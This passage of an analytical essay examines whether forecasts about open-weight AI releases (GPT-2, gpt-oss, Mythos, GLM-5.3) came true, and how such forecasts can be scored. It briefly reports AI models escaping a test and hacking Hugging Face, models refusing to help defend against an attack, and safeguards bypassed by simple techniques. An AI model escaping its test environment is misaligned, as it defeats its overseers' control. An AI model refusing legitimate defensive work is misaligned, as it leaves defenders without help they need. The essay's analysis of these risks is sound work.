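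OpenAI's warning gave no date, but Clark recalls that the company had seen the misuse as "imminent". If so, the forecast was wrong about timing, although a recollection five years later is weaker evidence than a stated date. Clark also says that GPT-2, despite its limits, caused such worry because OpenAI's researchers were already picturing its successors. They had found that models improved in a fairly regular way as they got larger.

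Clark thinks they imagined the wrong attacker. They had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, meaning a group with the skills and money of a leading AI company, but few such groups exist, even inside intelligence agencies. Misuse became common only after products like ChatGPT made language models easy for anyone to use. This fits the evidence from 2023, when most of the criminal chatbots that researchers could trace ran on OpenAI's commercial models and very few ran on LLaMA.

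OpenAI had also failed to anticipate that people would use language models to produce low-grade text for money, which Clark considered probably their most disruptive use. Filling a website with machine-written articles to earn advertising income didn't fit a list of malicious uses, because it isn't meant to sway voters or steal passwords. OpenAI had already found more mundane abuse than it had planned for when it reviewed GPT-3 misuse in 2022.

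Clark accepts that OpenAI didn't do enough experiments to support its warnings. He thinks a study comparing machine-written news with real articles gave the discussion some factual grounding. But nobody had tested whether GPT-2 could impersonate a person, so outsiders had little reason to trust the warning about impersonation.

Clark's criticism of the staged release is more speculative. He suspects that some researchers built their own versions to "prove us wrong" after OpenAI broke with the custom of publishing models. He names GROVER, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL, and thinks fewer people would have copied the model if OpenAI had published it. This is plausible for OpenGPT-2, whose makers thought the delay was futile. It is less convincing for GROVER, whose makers built it partly to detect fake news, and for CTRL, which had steering labels that GPT-2 lacked. Fewer copies wouldn't have meant fewer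 users, since anyone could have downloaded the original. His argument is therefore a reason to think that withholding GPT-2 achieved little, but not that publishing it would have kept it from spammers.

He also doubted that anyone could have controlled such a model for long. A public estimate put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019, and his own rough calculation put it at $250 in 2024. He doubled both figures to be cautious, which leaves the ratio the same:

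$100,000 ÷ $500 = 200

He wrote that "you cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in five years. How well this argument applies to a model depends on its starting price. A 200-fold fall over five years is about 2.9-fold a year, so a model that cost $100 million to train would still cost about $35 million a year later and $500,000 after five years. Secrecy could keep such a model from most criminals for some time, if nobody leaked the weights or published a rival.

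Clark's main lesson for policy was that people who understand a technology may correctly predict what it will be used for, but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and with how much harm. He concluded that they should be slow to justify present laws with imagined future dangers. He thought they should instead advocate a few ideas that would help in any future, because "a little goes a long way". He also called policy a "ratchet", because governments seldom give up powers once they have them. His cautionary example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appears to have discouraged the building of reactors.

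By 2024 he therefore increasingly disagreed with several proposals from people who shared his worries about AI, including licences for developing AI, rules that would make it harder or more expensive to deploy large open models, and a worldwide halt to development. He still thought governments might have to take significant action if AI kept improving as he expected, but he wasn't sure that supporters of regulation had considered how much it would restrict liberty.

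Clark kept one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI's effects on society and measure what AI systems can do. He thought this would help whatever happened, because so many policy disputes depend on how fast particular abilities are improving. He had pressed for more funding for NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre later tested DeepSeek-R1's safeguards for the US government.

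### OpenAI's two reversals

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly. He was speaking the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built the model. He expected it to be obvious to everyone within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

Sutskever argued that AI would eventually become so powerful that giving it away would make no sense. He didn't point to any harm that GPT-2 or another published model had done. He also said competition was, for now, a more important reason than safety for keeping GPT-4's details secret, though he expected that to change.

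Sutskever's 2023 reversal was smaller than it sounded. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's founding, he wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building advanced AI, and that sharing research would help with recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a dispute with Musk. Sutskever already expected OpenAI to become less open three years before it released GPT-2, so his 2023 statement can't be a lesson from that release.

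He had forecast that everyone would come to agree, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of his own company, did not. On 31 January 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that the change wasn't the company's highest priority.

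DeepSeek had released R1 eleven days earlier. In March Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests, and in August OpenAI released gpt-oss. That month he told CNBC that without such a release, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. "That was a factor in our decision, for sure," he said, although not the only one.

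Altman's change of mind therefore followed evidence about competitors rather than about danger. OpenAI still worried about misuse, as its tests of maliciously fine-tuned models show, and it kept its best models closed. A person could agree with Altman about gpt-oss and still agree with Sutskever about a far more powerful system. Zuckerberg also changed course on Llama as Meta's competitive position changed.

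### Connor Leahy

Connor Leahy changed his mind more than once. In 2019 he planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 and argued publicly that this would do more good than harm, but he decided against it after talking with OpenAI and others. He had come to think that developers needed a habit of holding back when one of them raised a safety concern, because that habit would matter once somebody built a truly dangerous model. This reason would have applied even if his copy had been as good as the original.

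Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 to publish large language models. He argued that big companies already had such models and that safety researchers needed them too. But in 2022 he started Conjecture, a company working on AI that people can reliably control, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He has since become a prominent campaigner against the race to build superhuman AI.

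When LLaMA leaked, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that GPT-J hadn't caused any documented abuse. Leahy's move towards caution is best read as a response to how quickly models were improving, so it is little evidence about whether publishing GPT-J was a mistake.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

In April 2026 Anthropic, Clark's own company, announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to secure software, a decision much like the one he had criticised. Anthropic had far more evidence of risk than OpenAI had offered for GPT-2. Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the announcement caused "industrywide panic".

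Lambert first warned against overreacting. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he pointed out that people had called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 and again after GPT-4, and that both scares had passed. He thought abilities took 6 to 18 months to spread from a closed lab to open models, which gave society time to prepare. He also expected cost to limit attackers, guessing that a model of Mythos's size would need something like 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. But he allowed that hacking was a more tangible danger than the earlier ones and might make it "morally grey" to publish models above a certain level.

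An open rival arrived sooner than he expected. In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, at first available only to trusted partners, according to the WIRED story *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai soon released the weights, and Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists the model among that month's open releases. GLM-5.3 came less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, although Anthropic must have had Mythos for some time before announcing it.

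Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

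On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed, so the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. He also said that people who feared open models had in effect made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

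Two weeks later, several serious flaws in widely used software became public within days of one another, and people began calling the month "Black October". *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the worst flaw, which was in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites according to one estimate it quotes. The flaw let attackers take over the computer that ran a site. Some websites shut down until they could install the fix, and the Internet Archive went offline for a time. Amazon reported that attackers had been using the flaw since 17 October, four days before the official announcement.

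Lambert returned to his claim on 25 October in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, where he and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong and what would change their minds. Lambert (2026) gave a fuller answer five days later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He began by looking up what the other side had forecast in April.

| Forecaster | What they wrote or said about Mythos-like abilities spreading | How it compares with events by the end of October |
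|---|---|---|
| Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast | "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos | No disaster, but they got a similar model months later |
| Anthropic | The fallout "could be severe" | Too vague to fail |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI | "It would be chaos" | Partly right: chaos for people who run websites and large software services |

Lambert considered Mowshowitz's version the most reasonable. Some critics had told him that AI safety researchers never promised a true disaster. Lambert replied that what the public and the government took from the researchers' warnings mattered, regardless of their exact wording. That is a fair complaint about communication but a poor way to score a forecast, because it holds forecasters responsible for other people's exaggerations.

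He "largely" stood by his October claim but said he was nervous about it and wasn't a security expert. He still thought that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. As an example, he cited *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a web browser for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious page. But the low price weakens his April argument that cost would keep such abilities from most attackers.

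He mainly withdrew the word "fine". He wrote that he should have defined it and given more credit to safety researchers who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He now expected companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they work with software. Someone who already expected a difficult few years might still call that fine, but for anyone else the word understated the difficulty.

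The quiet September and the turbulent October are both weak tests of Lambert's claim, which was about a leak in April, when defenders had only just received Mythos. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had had months to work, and Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through the programme. An attacker with the same abilities in April would have faced less secure software. The lack of attacks publicly traced to GLM-5.3 is also weak evidence after one month, since private use leaves few traces.

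October's events don't refute Lambert either. Researchers found the PHP flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, and reported them so that others could fix them. A rise in disclosed flaws can therefore mean that defenders are succeeding. The attackers may have used an open model, a closed model or no model at all. The Internet Archive's staff repaired their older software with Claude and ran simulated attacks on it with models on their own computers. This gives some support to Lambert's belief that open models can help with defence.

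Mowshowitz cautions against taking comfort from the outcome. He compares the episode to the Y2K bug, the date fault that programmers repaired before the year 2000, and thinks things could have gone very badly without the work people put into prevention. If he is right, the warnings are part of the reason no disaster happened. The argument is reasonable, but anyone could make it whenever a disaster doesn't happen, so it needs support from details such as Amazon's report of early attacks.

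### Evidence or position?

| Person | Moved towards | What had changed | Where their interest lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, 2023 | Secrecy | More powerful models and more competitors | Secrecy, which protected GPT-4 from rivals |
| Leahy, by 2023 | Caution | More powerful models | Probably caution, given Conjecture's work |
| Clark, 2024 | Fewer restrictions | Five years in which misuse came late and stayed fairly mild | Mixed |
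| Altman, 2025 | Publishing some weights | R1's success | Publishing, to compete with Chinese models |
| Lambert, October 2026 | Slightly more caution | A run of serious software flaws | Openness |

The two people who reviewed their own forecasts in detail both moved at least partly against their interests. Clark co-founded a company that sells closed models and would gain if governments made open models harder to release. He opposed such restrictions, although the lighter regulation he favoured would also benefit developers of closed models. Lambert was a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, when Turing Post interviewed him about them in early 2026. He made his own case harder to argue by admitting that such models might bring serious disruption.

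Altman and Sutskever both moved toward positions that suited OpenAI at the time. They may have been sincere, but company leaders can't easily announce a view that would hurt the company, so their public statements are weaker evidence of what they believe about the danger.

Many people kept their views after the same events in 2026. After the Mythos announcement, Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argued that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders. That July, Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who writes as antirez, still ranked open weights as the mildest of AI's risks. He expected the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory during a test of a new model, much as OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. By mid-August, Anthropic had disclosed similar cases. In *Lessons from the hacks* (2026), Lambert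 worried that companies competing to grow were poorly suited to managing such fast changes.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an incident that supporters of openness could cite. Users of a closed model accidentally launched a significant cyberattack. Other closed models refused to help with the defence because of their safety rules, but an open model helped to stop the attack. The case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, but one incident can't show how often open models help attackers.

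On the other side, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* in August that a law that lets anyone publish any open model can't deal with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. By October the dispute had become a public argument between Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a Newsroom America article, notes that both sides have a lot of money at stake. Amodei's company competes with open models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia gains if many separate firms train AI and none grows large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is hosting models for others to download.

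Some arguments for openness hardly depend on how much hacking occurs. Uren (2026) wrote in June, before GLM-5.3, that open models had come so close to the frontier that the debate over withholding Mythos was moot. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that restricting access concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies and diverts money from strengthening software. Someone who holds that view could accept all of Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3 and still oppose restrictions on open models.

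## Why is it so hard to say whose predictions were right?

Almost nobody who made predictions about these releases gave a date, a quantity and a probability, so people could argue over who was right even if they had a complete record of what happened. The actual record is very incomplete, because people can use downloaded models in private. Some researchers have begun to publish forecasts specific enough to check against events. In the first results, AI models matched experts on a virology test years earlier than forecasters expected, but helped beginners in a laboratory less than forecasters expected.

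### Predictions without numbers

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that in February 2019 OpenAI had given an 80% chance that police would document a phishing campaign written with GPT-2 within two years, and that a critic had given 5%. If police documented none, the scores would be:

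OpenAI: (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64

Critic: (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

The critic would clearly have done better. But OpenAI actually wrote that people "could" misuse such models, which is compatible with either number. Anima Anandkumar's reply that the risks were still very far away is just as hard to score. Even a forecast with a number can be right by luck, so researchers average scores over many predictions, but most people in this debate made only a few.

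Some later warnings were no clearer. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* warned that 2026 would be a "really big year" for open-weight models and their risks. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 fits that warning, but almost any bad news about an open model would fit it too.

A dated forecast can be checked only if people agree on what has to happen by that date. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* gave late 2025 as the median estimate for when AI could support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit for novices on its main test. Whether the forecast came true depends on how much help counts as support,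 and on whether the evidence has to come from a laboratory.

### How much does silence prove?

Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The more likely people were to notice such misuse, the more reassuring it is that they saw none.

Imagine 100 releases, 50 of which lead to serious misuse. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore put the chance of misuse after any one release at 50%. If people notice serious misuse one time in ten, they notice it after 5 of those 50 releases and miss it after 45. The 50 harmless releases produce no reports either. Among the releases followed by silence, the share with serious misuse is:

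45 / (45 + 50) ≈ 47%

If people notice serious misuse eight times in ten, they miss it after only 10 releases, and the share is:

10 / (10 + 50) ≈ 17%

So a lack of reported misuse should be much more reassuring when misuse is easy to see. Downloaded weights leave no central record of use, so one in ten may be too high for a fraudster who runs a model at home. Everyone would notice an attack that killed thousands of people, though investigators might never learn which model the attackers had used, if any. The lack of a known catastrophe is therefore stronger evidence about the past than Özcan and colleagues suggest. But their main concern was the future, and a clean record for weak models is little evidence that much stronger ones are safe.

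Narayanan and Kapoor wrote after the LLaMA leak that people should worry less if a few more months passed without reports of malicious use. That is correct, but the reduction could be tiny. If malicious use had an independent one-in-ten chance of being discovered each month, it would take about 15 months without reports to lower the estimated probability that it was happening from 50% to 17%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a criminal who escapes notice in January will probably escape notice in February for the same reasons.

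Misuse can go on for years before researchers document it. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews from 2025 and early 2026 in which former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, said they had begun using AI years earlier. Interviews can reveal misuse that download counts and forum searches miss, but they depend on people leaving the group and being willing to talk.

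Boko Haram's use of AI is not specifically evidence against open weights. Juelich also describes a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from the hosted services ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. However, the companies that run these services may have records they can search after learning of a plot.

Even when people notice misuse, they seldom know how common it is. According to Bengio and colleagues, there are many well-documented cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, but little systematic data on how widespread or severe such misuse is.

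### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), PromptLock sent fixed instructions to gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, which ran on a separate server. The model generated short scripts, which PromptLock ran on the infected computer to search for, inspect, copy out and encrypt files.

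ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. ESET said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and that the program might be unfinished or only a demonstration. The function for destroying files did not work yet. The Bitcoin address in the instructions traced back to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator, and someone hoping to collect a ransom would be unlikely to use it.

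PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype that a team at New York University had built to warn defenders about AI-powered ransomware. The team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and contacted ESET the week after the announcement, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware*. ESET replied that its findings "remain valid" because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That describes the technique fairly, but no criminal was involved and nobody was attacked.

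In late August, readers could have taken PromptLock as early evidence that people who feared criminal misuse of gpt-oss were right. By 5 September, when Infosecurity Magazine added the university's role to its article, PromptLock showed only that such an attack was feasible. If the researchers had not come forward, people might still think an unknown criminal had been developing it.

The OECD runs a database that separates AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Its entry on PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype*, classes the event as a hazard. The database also uses AI to classify each news article in the entry. It classed articles from PCMag Australia, The Register and CyberScoop as describing a hazard, but articles from News Directory 3 and eNCA as describing an incident. A researcher who counted articles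 instead of events might therefore record two harmful incidents from PromptLock rather than none.

A case with real victims came to light the same week and involved a closed model. On 27 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude to automate data theft and extortion against more than 17 organisations. Anthropic can look for abuse on its own service, so people are more likely to hear about misuse of Claude than about equally harmful misuse of gpt-oss. Counting known cases would therefore tend to make open models look safer than they are.

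Even when a crime is confirmed, investigators may not be able to tell which release to blame. Recorded Future had to infer which model CopyCop used, partly from a stray remark about the model's knowledge cutoff. PromptLock's model was easier to identify because the program contained its name, but the program accessed gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, software that runs many other open models too. PromptLock's developers could probably have switched models with a small change, although another model might have refused the instructions or written scripts that failed.

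Security Boulevard also quotes Craig Fretwell, a security executive at Rackspace Technology, as saying that extortionists use GPT-4 and Llama 2 to find the most damaging material in stolen data. If a gang uses both, investigators couldn't say how much of the harm depended on Llama 2 without knowing what each model did and whether the other could have done it instead.

### When many releases each add a little

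Judging releases one at a time can miss an effect that they have together. Suppose three open models can each write the scripts for an attack, and a criminal uses one of them. If its developer had not published it, the criminal would have used another, so that release made no difference. The same would be true of either of the other two models if the criminal had picked it. But if none of the three developers had published, the attack might not have happened.

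Small additions can also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Imagine that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.3%, and that each of 20 releases adds 0.06 percentage points. The chance after all 20 is:

0.3% + 20 × 0.06% = 1.5%

The chance has risen fivefold, although no developer added more than 0.06 percentage points. Comparing each release with the models already available makes the total rise even harder to see. Going from 0.3% to 0.36% is a 20% increase, while going from 1.44% to 1.5% is an increase of about 4%. The last developer can therefore truthfully report a much smaller relative increase than the first, despite adding the same amount of danger.

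OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models in this way. The next developer could include gpt-oss in the comparison and find that a somewhat better model also adds only a little. Counting only the months before a rival model appears has a similar flaw, because the rival's developer can point to the earlier release.

One remedy is to add a second comparison, against a fixed date. A developer could report how much its model adds to the open models already available, and also how much all open models, including the new one, add to the tools people had at the end of 2022. It would be unfair to judge one developer by the second figure, which includes everyone else's releases, but a government could use it to see whether the overall danger was growing. Benefits should be measured both ways too, since one more cheap model may save buyers very little even if open models as a group save them a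 great deal.

This matters most if AI changes crime and terrorism gradually. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If that is right, perhaps no single release will ever cause a visible jump in harm.

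### Warnings that prevent the harm

Mowshowitz's comparison with the Y2K bug suggested that a warning might prevent the harm it describes. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a 2025 survey, shows how large this effect could be. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

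The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if frontier models also had to be closed and have safeguards against prompts that bypass their rules, and if sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. By this estimate the precautions would remove about nine tenths of the added risk:

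(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

Suppose that AI reaches this level, governments adopt all the precautions, and 2028 passes without an epidemic. A critic could call the warning a false alarm, and the experts could reply that the precautions worked. The outcome would be weak evidence for either claim, because the experts had estimated a 98.75% chance of no epidemic that year even if governments took none of the precautions.

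The safeguards that companies added to their models in 2025 create a similar problem. If no novice builds a weapon with those models, the safeguards may have worked, or the models may never have been useful enough to help. Open models of similar ability offer a partial test, because users can remove their safeguards. If there is no sign that those models caused harm either, and people would probably have noticed any harm, the danger was probably smaller than the companies feared.

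Bengio and colleagues call the wider difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Forecasts that events can test

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. Stephen Casper, a co-author who had earlier given the vague warning about 2026, said in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that an attack counts if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from existing AI laws, so the researchers can't easily move them later.

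Casper also told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This is easier to check than "a really big year", but it would not settle the argument over open release, because it covers both kinds of model. People might also decide that a closed model's safeguards were poor simply because the attack succeeded, unless the researchers say in advance which models they consider poorly safeguarded. The nine predictions also concern how an attack will happen rather than whether it will, so nobody can score them until one happens.

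In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert thought the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

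Later forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues before those results were known. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

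| Question | Median or majority forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match the best virology team on the test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| How many novices will finish the three main laboratory tasks with the internet alone? | 12% | 6.6% |
| How many will finish them with language models as well? | 27% | 5.2% |
| How many would finish with language models in a 2026 repeat? | 7% | Needs a new trial |
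| How many would finish with language models in a 2030 repeat? | 11% | Needs a new trial |
| Will people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028? | 0.3% chance | Due at the end of 2028 |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but were furthest off. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with language models would succeed, compared with the superforecasters' 16%. Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone on 12 questions with known answers. Ten of the top 15 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. This is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge, because the groups were small and the differences between their forecasts of the trial were not statistically significant.

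Of the 65 forecasters who learned the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also estimated in advance what the risk would be if a future trial found that 25% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median of those estimates was 0.7%. Giving such estimates in advance makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence.

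The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The 2025 experts thought AI that matched the best virology team would bring the yearly risk to 1.5%. AI had reached that level by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet their forecasters put the risk at only 0.3%. The surveys used different people and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, which may explain part of the gap. But the laboratory trial suggests that the 2025 experts may also have overestimated how much a high test score would add to the risk.

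The epidemic forecasts state a date, a size and a probability, but events will take a very long time to show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was closer. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is:

At 0.3% a year: 0.997^10 ≈ 0.97

At 1.5% a year: 0.985^10 ≈ 0.86

After ten years without an event, someone who initially thought the two rates were equally likely should give the lower one a probability of only about 53%.

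Forecasts of more frequent events are more useful in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about financial losses from cybercrime and about when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Cybercrime losses occur every year, so errors in those forecasts should show up quickly, though a rise in losses would not prove that AI caused it.

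Researchers can also divide a rare disaster into stages. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a six-parameter model that covers how many people have the intent and resources, how often they would succeed at the technical work and at the attack itself, whether an epidemic would follow, and how many people would die. A laboratory trial can test part of the technical stage before any attack happens, but it can't show how many people would attempt one.

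### What a release forecast should state

A forecast about a release needs seven details before anyone can score it properly:

- **Event:** what has to happen, in terms that a supporter and a critic would apply in the same way.
- **Deadline:** the date by which it has to happen.
- **Size:** the minimum number of victims, users, companies or dollars.
- **Probability:** a percentage, so that a scoring rule can be used.
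- **Comparison:** what the forecaster expects without the release, and which existing models and tools that includes.
- **Response:** which safeguards, laws or other precautions the forecast assumes.
- **Evidence:** who will decide whether the event happened, from what records, and how likely those records are to reveal it.

For Heron, the invented model from the hospital invoice example, a critic could write: "If the company publishes the weights and hospitals keep their present defences, there is a 30% chance that within a year police will document at least 100 hospitals that received false invoices written with Heron. If the company offers only a monitored service, the chance is 10%." The critic should add that police would detect perhaps half of such campaigns. The company could answer with its own estimates of 5% if it publishes the weights and 4% if it offers only the monitored service.

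Suppose the company publishes Heron and police document 130 such hospitals within the year. The critic's Brier score is 0.49 and the company's is 0.90, so the critic, with the lower score, did better. But nobody can score the forecasts for a monitored service, because the company never offered one, so the critic's claim that publication would add 20 percentage points remains untested. Testing it would take similar pairs of forecasts for many proposed releases, only some of which went ahead.
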